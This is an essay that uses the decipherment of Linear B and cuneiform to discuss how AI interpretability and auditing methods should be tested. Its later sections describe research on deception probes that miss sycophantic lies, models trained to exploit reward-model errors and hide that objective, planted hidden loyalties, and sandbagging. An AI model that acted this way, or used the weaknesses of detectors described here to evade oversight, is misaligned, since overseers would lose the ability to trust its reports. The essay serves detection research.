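Most Linear B tablets are palace lists, made up of words, numerals and pictures of what the scribe was counting. Scholars could therefore tell what many tablets were about before they knew how any of the signs sounded. Alice Kober noticed that the word before a total had one form for men and certain animals and another for women and other animals, so the language distinguished genders. She also found words that had a short form and two forms longer by one sign. She died in 1950, before anyone had deciphered the script.

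Michael Ventris, an English architect, took her method further. Chadwick (1970), in *The Decipherment of Linear B*, follows his working notes step by step. Scholars refer to the signs by number, and the word for "total" is 05-12 beside men and 05-31 beside women. By the same reasoning as with *buono* and *buona*, signs 12 and 31 probably share a consonant. Other words changed their last sign from 42 to 54, or from 02 to 60, in the feminine. If all the masculine endings had one vowel and all the feminine endings another, as in Latin *bonus* and *bona*, then 12, 42 and 02 share a vowel, and so do 31, 54 and 60.

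Ventris found more links where scribes had spelt a name two ways or corrected one sign to another. By September 1951 he had arranged the signs in a grid with five columns for vowels and fifteen rows for consonants. Here is a small part of the grid from early 1952. The letters are the sounds he worked out that June.

| | i | o | a |
|---|---|---|---|
| **t** | 37 | 05 | 66 |
| **n** | 30 | 52 | 06 |
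| **s** | 41 | 12 | 31 |
| **m** | 73 | 15 | 80 |
| **k** | | 70 | |

Ventris suspected that some of Kober's words were names of towns, because they headed lists of very different goods and many occurred at only one site. To test this he needed a few sounds. He guessed that sign 08 was *a* because it was so common at the start of words. He based two more guesses on Cypriot, a later syllabary that scholars could already read. Its sign for *na* resembled 06, and its sign for *ti* resembled 37. If both guesses were right, every sign in 06's row began with *n* and every sign in 37's column ended in *i*. Sign 30 was in both, so it had to be *ni*.

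The tablets from Knossos, in Crete, were likely to mention its harbour town, Amnisos. A script that wrote only whole syllables would spell the name roughly *a-mi-ni-so*. Ventris looked for a word with sign 08 first and sign 30 third, and found only one that fit, 08-73-30-12. He had already placed sign 73 in the *i* column without using the name, and *mi* belongs in that column, so the name agreed with his earlier work. The name also implied that sign 12 was *so*. The common word 70-52-12 then ended in *no-so*, and its first sign was in the *o* column, which suggested *ko-no-so*, or Knossos.

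The grid now gave sounds for words that had not been used to make these guesses. Sign 05 shared a row with *ti* and a column with *so*, which made it *to*. Sign 31 shared a row with *so* and a column with *na*, which made it *sa*. The two forms of "total" then read *to-so* and *to-sa*, which look like the Greek *tossos* and *tossa*, "so much" or "so many".

Ventris had long favoured a language related to Etruscan. His note of 1 June 1952 asked whether the tablets were in Greek, but he introduced it as "a frivolous digression" and warned that the idea would probably end in absurdities. He then found more Greek words as he transcribed more texts, and on 1 July he announced on BBC radio that the language was Greek.

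John Chadwick, a Cambridge specialist in Greek dialects, heard the broadcast and obtained a copy of the grid. In four days he found 23 plausible Greek words, some of which Ventris had not noticed. He and Ventris had also independently thought of some of the same new sign values. These results were encouraging, but both men had been working on the same tablets.

### Bennett's doubt and the tripod tablet

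Emmett Bennett, the American scholar who had edited the tablets from Pylos in southern Greece, was not yet persuaded. In July 1952 he told Ventris that he disliked how freely a reader could supply missing letters. Under Ventris's rules, scribes left out *l*, *m*, *n*, *r* and *s* at the end of a syllable, wrote *l* and *r* with the same signs, and did not distinguish *k*, *kh* and *g*. So *ka-ko* could stand for *khalkos*, "bronze", and *pa-ka-na* for *phasgana*, "swords".

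Bennett also worried about circularity. Ventris had adopted the rules, and many of the sign values, because they produced Greek on the tablets he had. The words used to fix a value could not also confirm it, as with Champollion's *m* in Ramses. Bennett wrote in October that he would probably go on believing in the decipherment one day and doubting it the next.

By then the tablet that would settle the matter, now known as PY Ta 641, was in Athens, but nobody could read it. The American archaeologist Carl Blegen had found it at Pylos in two pieces, on 4 and 10 June 1952. The excavators coated it in lime and locked it in a box, which went to Athens in late July. It was not fit to study until the spring of 1953, after cleaning. Blegen then tried Ventris's values on it.

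| Words on the tablet | Greek meaning | Picture and number beside them |
|---|---|---|
| *ti-ri-po-de* | two tripods | three-legged cauldron, 2 |
| *ti-ri-po* | tripod | three-legged cauldron, 1 |
| *di-pa … qe-to-ro-we* | vessel with four "ears" | vessel with four handles, 1 |
| *di-pa-e … ti-ri-o-we-e* | two vessels with three "ears" | vessel with three handles, 2 |
| *di-pa … ti-ri-jo-we* | vessel with three "ears" | vessel with three handles, 1 |
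| *di-pa … a-no-we* | vessel without "ears" | vessel without handles, 1 |

Greeks called the handles of a pot its ears. Early Greek had a special ending for two of something, and *ti-ri-po-de* and *di-pa-e* have that ending here beside the numeral 2. The words missing from the table mean "larger" and "smaller", and Ventris and Chadwick already knew them from lists of older and younger children. Blegen wrote to Ventris: "All this seems too good to be true. Is coincidence excluded?"

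Chadwick calls the odds against coincidence astronomical but does not calculate them. We can estimate them roughly. Suppose the values were all wrong, each sign could stand for any of 60 syllables, and the loose spelling rules would let a reader accept 5 of the 60 in any given place. Each wrong value would then have a 1 in 12 chance of looking right. *Ti-ri-po*, *qe-to-ro* and *a-no* contain eight different signs, so the chance that all eight look right is 1 in 12⁸, or about 1 in 430 million. The scribe might have described the vessels in other ways, but even if ten Greek words would have been suitable in place of each of these three, the chance is only about 1 in 430,000, without counting the match between word endings and numerals.

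Secondary accounts disagree about when this persuaded people. Blegen's letter dates from 16 May 1953. That agrees with Chadwick's memory of an excited telephone call from Ventris in May, and with two letters from Ernst Sittig, a German scholar who had a rival decipherment. On 22 May Sittig still wrote "If you are right", and a week later he wrote that the new inscription removed all doubt.

Nobody could yet read this tablet in October 1952, so it cannot have changed the mind of Sterling Dow of Harvard by then, as some accounts claim. October 1953 would fit, and by April 1954 Dow was supporting the decipherment in the *New York Times*. *The Acceptance of the Greek Solution for Linear B* (Tracy 2018) draws on the letters of the people involved and gives Dow and Blegen leading roles in the decipherment's reception in North America. Bennett also finally accepted the decipherment because of the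 tripod tablet.

Even on this tablet some words remained obscure. The word *a3-ke-u*, which comes straight after "two tripods", may be a man's name. No known Greek word quite fits *qe-to*, which stands beside three jars, though Bennett suggested an early form of *pithos*, a storage jar. In one entry the adjective has the ending for two beside the numeral 1. Chadwick explains this as a slip by the scribe, who was about to write an entry for two vessels. He is probably right, but someone defending a wrong reading could explain away mismatches in the same way, so such explanations should be rare.

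A second piece of new evidence appeared in 1955, when Chadwick found a fragment in the museum at Iraklion that fitted the broken edge of a known tablet. Decades earlier Arthur Evans, who excavated Knossos, had noticed a word beside pictures of young horses on that tablet. With Cypriot values it would read *po-lo*, much like Greek *polos*, "foal", but he dismissed this because he was sure the language could not be Greek. The fragment showed half a horse's head and carried the missing first words of the two lines, *i-qo* and *o-no*, which are close to the Greek for "horse" and "ass".

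### Beattie's objections

Arthur Beattie, professor of Greek at Edinburgh, published the first serious attack on the decipherment in 1956. He doubted the grid, which he had tried and failed to reconstruct. He also noted that readers could not tell which words Ventris had used to fix the sign values and which he had then read using those values. This was a fair complaint, because Ventris and Chadwick's 1953 article presenting their case had left out the undeciphered grid. Chadwick accepts the blame for not explaining the process clearly.

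Chadwick answered that the words check one another, whichever came first. He illustrated this with a toy code in which a message contains the nouns XYZ and ZYX, the verbs XY and ZY, and the adjectives XYYZ and YZZ. If X is G, Y is O and Z is D, the words are *god*, *dog*, *go*, *do*, *good* and *odd*. If someone guesses *cat* for the first noun, the second becomes *tac* and the rest are nonsense too. Linear B has many more signs, but the same few dozen syllables recur in hundreds of words, so a wrong value should soon turn other words into nonsense.

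Beattie's second objection was to the spelling. Critics counted up to 70 syllables that the sign *ka* might represent, which seemed to allow 70³, or 343,000, readings of a three-sign word. Chadwick replied that some signs, such as *mi* and *u*, were much less ambiguous, that choosing a value for one sign often ruled out values for the next, and that the result had to be a word that fit its context.

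Chadwick was less convincing about *qe-ra-di-ri-jo*, which Beattie thought nobody could twist into Greek. He offered the name *Telandrios*, built from the Greek for "far" and "man", but conceded that no such name is on record. Beattie could have taken this as proof that the method could turn anything into a Greek name. Chadwick regarded personal names as the least certain part of the decipherment, and they make up at least 65% of the words complete enough to interpret.

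Another critic, Douglas Young, told a story that scholars had spelt their own names in Linear B and could read every one as the name of a Greek god. This would have been a damaging null baseline, because the method would have produced Greek readings from text that was not Greek. Palaima (2020) considers the story apocryphal and tries the exercise on the critics' names. Young's own name becomes *do-u-ka-ra jo-u-ka*, which is not the name of a Greek god, and the names of Beattie and four other sceptics do not produce one either. Six names are a small sample, but enough to refute the claim that every name works.

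Beattie accepted that the tripod tablet had done more than anything else to convince classicists. He attributed its matches to chance, helped by the many sounds each sign could have. How plausible this is depends on how loose the rules were. If a reader could accept half of all syllables in any place, rather than 5 in 60, the eight signs would match by chance once in 256 (2⁸) attempts. If ten words would have suited each of the three positions, there would be 1,000 combinations to try, and a match would be nearly certain. But a reader using rules that loose would also have found Greek in the critics' names.

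Other sceptics thought it odd that a scribe would write "tripod" and then draw one. Chadwick compared this to writing a sum on a cheque in both words and figures. He also noted that Linear B scribes used the pictures only with numerals, to show what was being counted.

In 1958 Beattie changed his argument, alleging that Ventris had seen the tablet, or a photograph of it, before completing the decipherment. Blegen published a correction the next year. The tablet had been locked away until late July 1952, after Ventris had announced his solution, and it was illegible until 1953. Beattie then claimed that Ventris had seen a similar tablet and destroyed it. Thompson (2019), in *The Ventris–Chadwick Correspondence and the Decipherment of Linear B*, lists a newspaper article from that May in which Beattie made a comparison with the Piltdown hoax, a forged human fossil. There was no evidence that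 the destroyed tablet had existed, and no discovery could have disproved Beattie's claim.

Most English-speaking specialists had accepted the decipherment by 1960, although one of its supporters, Leonard Palmer, still reported widespread agnosticism in 1965. Acceptance was almost universal by the 1980s, but some German-speaking scholars did not accept it until the early 1990s.

### Why the tripod tablet was a strong test

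Before anyone could read the tablet, Ventris had mailed copies of his working notes, mistakes included, to other scholars, so his sign values were on record and he could not quietly change them. In *Don't Just "Fix It in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that correct predictions about unseen data are a main reason to trust a scientific theory, and that AI researchers rarely make any. Their example is Darwin, who saw an orchid with a nectar tube nearly 30 cm long and predicted that a moth with a tongue about as long must exist. Naturalists found the moth about four decades later.

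The tablet was also a stricter test than earlier material. Most tablets have a word beside a picture, and a wrong reading can often produce some word that suits a man or a sheep. The pictures on this tablet showed different numbers of handles, and the words had to vary with them. Another list of personal names would have been just as new, but almost any reading could have passed because a name can sound like anything.

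The more likely a wrong reading is to fail a held-out test, the more useful the test is. Researchers who test models often hold out a random fifth of their examples so that the reading can't be fitted to them. But the held-out examples share any accidental pattern in the source, so a reading based on that pattern will pass. This would happen, for example, if every doctor in the source sentences were a man.

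### Features that change meaning between datasets

A researcher who labels a neuron or a feature usually looks at passages from one collection of text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that this can be misleading. For single neurons in BERT, they collected the sentences from each of several datasets that activated the neuron most strongly. The sentences from one dataset often had an obvious theme, but in another dataset the same neuron could seem to represent something else. Combinations of neurons behaved the same way.

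They blamed this partly on the geometry of BERT's activations and partly on the datasets, each of which covered a narrow slice of English. For example, a neuron might respond to short sentences with a capitalised name near the end. The sentences that activate it most might all be about battles in a collection of encyclopedia articles and about celebrities in a collection of questions. Labelling the neuron "battles" or "celebrities" would accurately describe those sentences but miss the pattern it responds to.

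In 2025, Google DeepMind found a related failure with SAEs on a model much larger than BERT. Its interpretability team trained probes to detect users with harmful intentions, then tested them on prompts unlike the training data, including jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Ordinary probes on the raw activations did almost perfectly, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe using one SAE feature could not fit even the training data well. Probes using around 20 features fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones.

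A team that ran only the test on similar prompts would have thought the 20 features captured harmful intent. The researchers also trained probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. These generalised worse than probes on the original activations, so the SAE had probably discarded some relevant information. Partly because of these results, the researchers gave SAE research a lower priority. They had tested one task with one family of SAEs, but Kantamneni and colleagues got a similar result that year across 113 datasets. SAE probes did not consistently beat simpler methods under any of four difficult conditions, including a change in the kind of data.

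### Deception probes on new kinds of lie

The simplest probes show clearly what can go wrong. *Beyond Liars' Bench* includes one called the mass-mean probe, which takes the average activations on deceptive examples, subtracts the average on honest ones, and uses the difference as its direction:

w = mean(deceptive) − mean(honest)

A difference-of-means probe computes a direction w by subtracting the average activations on non-deceptive prompts from the average on deceptive ones. It scores a new example by w·h, where h is the example's activations, and labels the example deceptive if the score is above a threshold. The direction w includes everything that differs on average between the two groups. If the deceptive prompts were longer, or came with an instruction to pretend, w will partly represent length or pretending. A logistic probe learns its direction by fitting the labels instead, but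 it can rely on the same differences.

*Rift* (2026) shows how a test can appear to rule this out without doing so. The researchers collected honest and false answers from a small Qwen model on 12 facts each from geography, science and history, then trained a probe on one subject and tested it on the other two. The probe trained on history had a perfect AUROC of 1.000 on all three subjects. AUROC, also called AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer, so guessing gives 0.5.

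However, every lie came from a prompt that proposed a game of fiction, and every honest answer came from a short, direct question. The paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise this difference in wording. Changing the subject from history to chemistry kept the difference, so the probe could still rely on it. A stricter test would train the probe on one format of lie and test it on another. Cundy and Gleave's 2025 DolusChat dataset pairs a truthful and a dishonest response to the same prompt, so the prompt can't reveal which response is dishonest.

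The most encouraging result came from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). They trained probes on simple material, such as statements a model made when told to be honest or deceptive. They then tested the probes on Llama 3.3 70B in quite different situations, such as hiding insider trading and deliberately doing badly on a safety evaluation. AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses.

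These are impressive scores on unfamiliar material, but a false alarm rate of 1% can be a serious problem. Suppose a model gives 100,000 replies and 100 of them are deceptive. The probe would catch at least 95 of the deceptive replies but would also flag about 999 honest ones, so only about one flag in eleven would be correct. The 1% rate was also measured on conversations unrelated to deception, and honest replies about fraud or secrets might set off the probe more often. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues thought the performance was not yet good enough for a robust defence.

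Later tests on a wider range of lies gave less even results. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) used the same Llama model and trained a probe on each of five kinds of truth, including logical, ethical and fictional truth. Each probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind and did well on the other four. None of them detected sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, or "expectation-inverted" lies, in which the setting reverses what the listener expects. Probes from earlier research missed these lies too.

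A probe trained on the expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. This is much worse than guessing: it ranked a true and a false statement in the wrong order about 72% of the time. The same probe was nearly perfect on the kind of lie it was trained on, so an auditor who tested it only on those lies would have trusted it.

When the researchers trained one probe on all the kinds together, it did well on all of them. This shows that some direction in the activations separates truth from falsehood across every kind they tried, so poor transfer between two datasets doesn't prove that no such direction exists. It doesn't show that the combined probe would detect a kind of lie missing from its training data, because they held no kind out for testing.

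The study also compared chat models with their base models, which developers had not yet trained to be assistants. In the base models, probes transferred much better between sycophancy and the five kinds of truth. Assistant training seems to have moved the models' representation of sycophancy away from those of other kinds of untruth, so a probe that passes its tests on one version of a model may fail on the next.

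In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue that a single detector is the wrong goal. They found that earlier probes gave false alarms on honest responses even in straightforward cases. The best universal probe raised the AUROC by only 0.032. Choosing the best probe for each type of deception raised it by 0.108, but they chose after seeing the results, which inflates the measured gain. Experiments on synthetic data suggested that most of this gain was achievable if the type of deception was known in advance. A company monitoring for one specific fraud may know the type, but an auditor looking for hidden deception usually won't.

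They also traced 70.6% of the variation in performance to the pair of instructions that produced the honest and deceptive training examples. A report that gives a probe's accuracy but not these instructions therefore omits the choice that affected performance most.

Some probes fail because they detect something other than what they are named for. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier probes on a model playing characters whose answers contradict the facts. It notes that developers present some probes as deception probes but often effectively train them as lie detectors. A lie detector may miss a model that misleads someone with carefully selected truths. If it has instead learned to recognise false statements, it may also give false alarms, since an actor playing a flat-earther makes such statements without lying to the audience. The paper reports failures on role-play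 and identifies training data as the biggest difference between the eight probes, which all use the same simple linear form.

When a probe fails on new material, the cause may be the probe or the activations. *Beyond Liars' Bench* tests which by training a fresh probe on half of the new dataset and scoring it on the other half, which gives a ceiling for the original probe. If the original scores 0.60 and the fresh probe scores 0.95, the activations distinguish lies from honest answers there, and the original used the wrong direction. If the fresh probe also scores about 0.60, a linear probe at that layer may be unable to tell them apart. A high ceiling can still mislead, because the fresh probe can exploit shortcuts in the new dataset, as the one in *Rift* may have done.

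### Planning a held-out test for an audit

Suppose a team has built a lie-detecting probe from lies that a model was instructed to tell, and wants to use it on an agent that buys supplies for a company. Before anyone collects test data, the team could write down which layer the probe will read, the threshold for flagging a reply as a lie, and the results that would count as failure. For example, the probe might fail if it catches fewer than 80% of lies, or flags more than 2% of honest replies, in any one setting. Judging the probe by its worst setting rather than its average prevents good results on easy cases from hiding a failure.

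Someone outside the team could then collect cases in which the agent has its own reason to lie, such as an order it forgot to place. The honest cases should include replies to the same prompts and truthful discussions of fraud. A probe that had only learned to recognise instructions to deceive would miss the lies about the forgotten order, and a probe that responded to the topic of fraud would wrongly flag the truthful discussions.

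If the probe fails, the team can add the new cases to the probe's training data and try again. The team will then need different cases for the next test.

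## Tests against known answers and by independent readers

Scholars could check their reading of the tripod tablet against the pictures on it. Most new material has no such built-in check, so researchers need another way to test a reading. They can have several people read the same material without conferring, or they can use material whose correct reading someone already knows. Cuneiform scholars tried the first approach in 1857. AI researchers now use the second by planting flaws in models and asking auditors to find them.

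### Four sealed translations

Cuneiform is a script of wedge-shaped marks that scribes in ancient Mesopotamia pressed into clay. By the 1850s Edward Hincks, an Irish clergyman, and Henry Rawlinson, a British officer and diplomat, said they could read the Akkadian written in it, the language of Assyria and Babylon. They also said that many signs had several sound values. *El desciframiento de la escritura cuneiforme* (Torres Torres, 2007) reports that sceptical scholars objected that the Assyrians themselves could never have read such a script. Smithsonian magazine's *The Mystery of the World's Oldest Writing System Remained Unsolved* reports one critic's calculation that the eight signs Hincks read as "Nebuchadnezzar" allowed 393,216 readings, an average of about five values per sign.

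William Henry Fox Talbot, a pioneer of photography who had taken up cuneiform, proposed a test. The British Museum was about to publish a long inscription, and Rawlinson was preparing a translation. Talbot made his own translation and sent it sealed to the Royal Asiatic Society in London in March 1857. He argued that if he had waited and then endorsed Rawlinson's version, doubters would have attributed the agreement to Rawlinson's authority. The society invited Rawlinson, Hincks and Julius Oppert, a German-born scholar working for the French government, to send sealed translations of the same text.

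The inscription, about 800 lines on an eight-sided clay prism, records the deeds of Tiglath-Pileser I, who ruled Assyria around 1100 BC. Talbot thought it suitable because it changes subject abruptly and is full of names and specific facts, so a translator could not easily guess what came next. The four translators worked under unequal conditions. Hincks received his copy only in late April and translated 28 of the 54 paragraphs. Oppert translated 21, writing in English from his own imperfect copy. Rawlinson and Talbot went through the whole text, though Talbot skipped passages he found obscure.

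The society opened the packets on 20 May. Only three of the six people it had asked to judge were there to compare the versions. They found that all four translations described the same king, similar campaigns and the building of temples, often in nearly the same words. Where the versions differed most, the translators had often marked the passage as doubtful, so they had a fair idea of which parts they could not read.

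A modern edition, Oracc's *Tiglath-pileser I 01*, makes it possible to mark their work.

| Passage | Rawlinson | Hincks | Talbot | Oppert | Modern edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The storm god | Vul | Iv | Yem | Ao | Adad |
| A country that withheld tribute | Comukha | Qummukh | Kummikhi | Dummukh | Katmuḫi |
| Animals the king hunted | wild buffaloes | wild elephants | *amsi* (left untranslated) | not attempted | elephants |

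Hincks was right about the elephants, but he wrote that the king killed four of them, while Rawlinson correctly wrote ten. In another passage, a defeated ruler hands over 300 people, whom Rawlinson called "fugitive heretics" and Hincks "fugitive female slaves". The modern edition has 300 rebel families, so both men got the number right but misunderstood the noun.

The numbers matched almost everywhere, which impressed the judges. But one of them, the Egyptologist Gardner Wilkinson, noted that scribes wrote numbers with special signs instead of spelling them out. A translator could therefore read every number correctly and still have the wrong sounds for everything else. Similarly, the arithmetic on Linear A tablets works however *ku-ro* was pronounced.

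Horace Wilson, the society's president, compared the versions paragraph by paragraph and concluded that the test had almost settled the sounds of the signs, but he was less confident about the meanings of words. Two other judges were more cautious, and said they had compared the translations without judging how anyone had worked out the sign values. According to *The Athenaeum*, a literary magazine, the result ought to settle the question for good.

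### Mistakes that all the readers share

The test showed that different people could apply the method to a new text and get much the same result. This disproved the suspicion that Rawlinson and Hincks were making up their translations as they went along. The agreement would also show that the translations were correct if the four translators had no mistakes in common, but submitting their work in sealed envelopes couldn't guarantee that.

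One of the most striking matches was a list of 39 countries, which Rawlinson, Talbot and Oppert spelt almost identically. Hincks had not translated that paragraph. Wilson attributed the match at least partly to their all using sign values that Rawlinson and Hincks had proposed earlier. Anyone who applies the same values to the same signs will get the same names, even if the values are wrong.

The country that withheld tribute looks like an error of this kind. The four spellings resemble one another, and none has the *t* of Katmuḫi. Rawlinson and Talbot also both put the god Nabu in the name of the king's grandfather, where the modern edition has Nusku. The scribe wrote the storm god's name with a single sign for the whole word, so no list of syllables could supply the sound, and the four translators gave four different wrong names. A reader comparing the translations could tell from this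 disagreement that the translators did not know the god's name, but could not detect the apparent error about the country in the same way.

The judges found the closest match between Rawlinson and Hincks, whose translations may not have been fully independent even though the two were bitter rivals. Smithsonian magazine reports that in 1854 a British Museum curator sent Rawlinson a 12-page excerpt from Hincks's notebooks, including notes on Hincks's methods, without Hincks's permission. Nobody knows what use Rawlinson made of it.

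Agreement between two translators is much weaker evidence when they share a source of error. Suppose each misreads 10% of words, independently of the other, and a misread word can come out in any of 20 equally likely ways. They will make the same mistake on about one word in 2,000 (0.1 × 0.1 ÷ 20 = 0.0005) and both be right on 81% of words, so about one in 1,600 of their agreed readings will be wrong. If they also share a sign list that makes them both misread 5% of words in the same way, about one in 16 of their agreed readings will be wrong.

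Adding two more translators who use the same list makes this slightly worse. About 7% of the words on which all four agree are wrong, because a slip by any one translator breaks the agreement on a word the others read correctly, while all four still agree on the errors that come from the list.

If two interpretability teams use the same SAE, the same language model to label its features and the same collection of text, they may agree on a label because they got it from the same source. Their agreement would be stronger evidence for the label if they had trained separate SAEs on different text, and stronger still if one of them had used a method other than SAEs.

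### The Karatepe bilingual

A text whose meaning is already known can expose mistakes that every reader shares. Scholars of Luwian hieroglyphs, a script of ancient Anatolia and northern Syria once called Hittite, got such a text late in their work. *Karatepe, the Key to the Hittite Hieroglyphs* reports that the first decipherers had little hope of success because they had no bilingual text like the Rosetta Stone. They still worked out many sign values. In the late 1940s, archaeologists at Karatepe in southern Turkey found a long inscription in both the hieroglyphs and Phoenician, which scholars could read. It confirmed some of the earlier readings and corrected others.

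Some errors remained after the bilingual text was discovered. *Hieroglyphic Hittite* discusses four common signs. Scholars had read two of them as *i* and *a* since long before the discovery. Each of these had a partner that differed from it by a double stroke. Nobody had fully explained the stroke, but reading the partners as long vowels became the standard convention. Luwian Studies, a foundation with a stake in a dispute over one of the four signs, dates the reading of that sign as *i* from 1931 to 1973. By that dating, the reading lasted about 25 years after the discovery.

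A bilingual inscription shows what a word means, but it shows pronunciation only where both versions spell out the same name. Scholars had read the Luwian word for "this" with an *i* and now read it as *za*, as in Luwian texts written in cuneiform, but the Phoenician translation is "this" under either reading. Faucounau, in *Les signes homophones existent-ils véritablement dans l'écriture "hittite hiéroglyphique" ?*, quotes the scholars who revised these signs as saying that "the process of decipherment cannot yet be considered as completed".

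The known half of a bilingual inscription may also contain passages of uncertain meaning. At Karatepe, scholars settled the exact sense of at least one Phoenician phrase by consulting the hieroglyphic text.

### Networks with a known mechanism

Researchers can make the equivalent of a bilingual inscription for neural networks by building a network whose mechanism they already know. Tracr, a tool that Lindner and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, translates a short program into the weights of a transformer. For example, a researcher can compile a program that sorts a list, then check whether an interpretability method recovers its steps. Failure would be good reason to doubt the method. But the network is unusually tidy because it only runs that program, so a method that succeeds on it may still fail on a trained model that packs thousands of skills into the same weights.

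Researchers can also test a method on an ordinary trained model with a behaviour they have already explained. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* uses GPT-2 and sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where a sensible completion is a number above 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had partly worked out the mechanism in 2023. They found neurons in the later layers that together lower the scores of years before the starting year and raise the scores of years after it.

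Goodfire, an interpretability company, tested whether a newer, more automatic method would find the same thing. It trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features. This is a relative of the SAE that learns sparse features to predict what each MLP adds to its own layer and to all later ones. The researchers traced how these features affected one another on the 1711 sentence and took the 16 that contributed most to each of the ten most likely answers. They then varied the starting year to see which answers each feature made more likely.

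Many of the features were clearly about larger numbers. One contributed more than any other to the answer 18, and was most active before late dates in passages full of years, even when one was in Roman numerals. But it mostly favoured numbers above 60, almost regardless of the starting year, so it could favour 62 after a starting year of 90. Another feature affected the answer only when the starting year was 11, more like an entry in a lookup table than a comparison. A third, ranked 14th out of 137 in influence, favoured small numbers. A fourth favoured even numbers after odd ones, and was most active just before the second half of pairs like "pros and cons".

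Goodfire thinks the result validates the method's ability to find interesting structure, but concedes that it looks less clean than the original account. That seems a little generous if the result is meant as a test against a known answer. The researchers hand-picked the features with the clearest or most interesting interpretations, and they already knew that the model was comparing years. Someone who did not know this probably would not have worked out "greater than" from these features. For several of them, the passages on which the feature was most active suggested one role and its measured effect on the answer suggested another, and the researchers could not explain why.

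They offer two reasonable explanations. They selected features using a single sentence, whereas the earlier study had combined many, and they measured each feature's contribution in isolation. The extra features may also be real and missing from the original account. Because the mechanism was only partly known, the comparison can't show which account is wrong.

### A hidden objective and four teams

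In an auditing game, one team trains a model with a hidden flaw, and other teams try to find it without being told what it is. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic reported the best-known example in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025).

Developers often train chat models using reward models, separate networks that score answers in place of a person. Marks and colleagues gave their model the objective of getting high scores from reward models, even where that meant exploiting errors in the scoring. Its training data included invented documents about these errors, for example that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. The model then added chocolate to recipes where it did not belong. It also exploited errors that the documents described but that it had not been trained to exploit, which suggests that it had learned a general objective and not just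 a set of habits. They also trained the model to keep the objective secret.

Four teams had three days to find out what was wrong with a model that had a hidden objective. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and did not find it.

The successful teams had access to the model's internals and used SAEs, but they also had the training data. The fourth team had neither the weights nor the data, so the game can't show whether interpretability or the training data made the difference. The training data was a very strong clue because it described the supposed errors in plain English, and a team that found those documents had most of the answer.

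Marks and colleagues then tried eight techniques separately, this time knowing what they were looking for. SAE features could turn up evidence of the objective without the training data, and so could some purely behavioural methods. For instance, the model had learned to conceal the objective when answering as the assistant, but it could reveal it when asked to write the user's side of the conversation. SAEs were a useful source of leads, but the study does not show that a team with only SAEs and no knowledge of the objective would have found it.

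### Auditing agents and AuditBench

A game with four teams produces only four results, so researchers have turned to AI agents that can repeat the same audit many times. In July 2025 Anthropic reported that an agent without access to the training data found this model's hidden objective in 13% of its attempts. Combining the findings of many separate attempts raised the rate to 42%.

*AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models to practise on. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country, and does not admit to it when asked. An agent investigates each model with a set of tools, and the researchers vary the tools to see which ones help.

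The most effective tools used a second language model to generate varied prompts for the model under audit. Internal methods sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that relied only on the model's behaviour. Some tools worked well when tested alone but did not improve the agent's results. The agent may underuse a tool or misinterpret its output. Showing that an SAE can reveal a hidden behaviour is therefore weak evidence that an auditor using an SAE will find one.

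Activation oracles are promising but have had similar trouble. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. In late 2025, Karvonen and colleagues reported that their oracles recovered hidden information from models as well as or better than earlier methods that use a model's internals. But researchers who tested auditing agents in 2026 found no clear gain from giving them oracles. Oracles may improve, and agents that are better at using them might benefit more.

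*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (December 2025) found that simple internal methods did not reliably distinguish models underperforming on purpose from models that were bad at the task.

### From planted flaws to natural ones

All these results concern planted flaws, and natural flaws are probably harder to find. Researchers usually plant a flaw with a short burst of narrow training on top of a finished model, which can leave an obvious mark. Minder and colleagues showed in 2025 that such training changed a model's activations even on unrelated text, and that the changes revealed what the training had been about. A flaw that developed gradually over the whole of training might leave no such mark. The training method also matters. In AuditBench, the agent caught models trained on invented documents more often than models trained on examples of the behaviour. The model in the four-team game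 had learned from invented documents, so it may have been one of the easier kinds to catch.

Auditors in a game also know that there is something to find, so they will keep looking if a first search finds nothing, and they will take anything odd seriously. In a real audit, they might stop after the first search and dismiss the oddity as noise. If every model in a game has a flaw, the game also can't test whether auditors would report a flaw in a model that has none. A team that calls every model flawed will always be right that a flaw exists, though it may be wrong about what the flaw is.

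Researchers can fix some of this. They can mix the planted behaviour into a larger amount of ordinary training so that it leaves a fainter trace, or train models further to hide it, which made AuditBench's models harder to audit. They can also include models without planted flaws and not tell the auditors how many. If a team finds the flaw in 18 of 20 flawed models but also reports one in 9 of 20 clean models, its reports are much less reliable than the first figure suggests. Developers could also keep old versions of their models and, when they discover a real flaw in one by other means, test whether a new team finds it.

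Planted flaws still differ from natural ones. People can plant only flaws they have thought of, and auditors from the same field have probably thought of the same ones. The 1857 translators had a more serious version of this problem, because they all relied on the same sign values. So a game is better at showing that an audit doesn't work than at showing that it does, because a team that misses crude planted flaws has no good grounds for claiming that it would catch subtle natural ones.

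### Finding 20 flaws out of 20

Even if planted flaws were perfectly realistic, a short run of successes would leave a lot of doubt. Suppose a team finds all 20 of the flaws planted in 20 models. Its miss rate in the exercise is zero, but a team that normally misses one flaw in ten could also get through 20 models without a miss if it was lucky. Let m be the true miss rate. If the results are independent, the chance of finding all 20 is

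(1 − m)²⁰

At m = 0.10 this is about 12%, so nobody should be surprised to see it. The usual 95% limit is the value of m at which the chance falls to 5%:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that it misses at most about 14% of flaws like these. If it had missed one of the 20, the limit would be about 22%.

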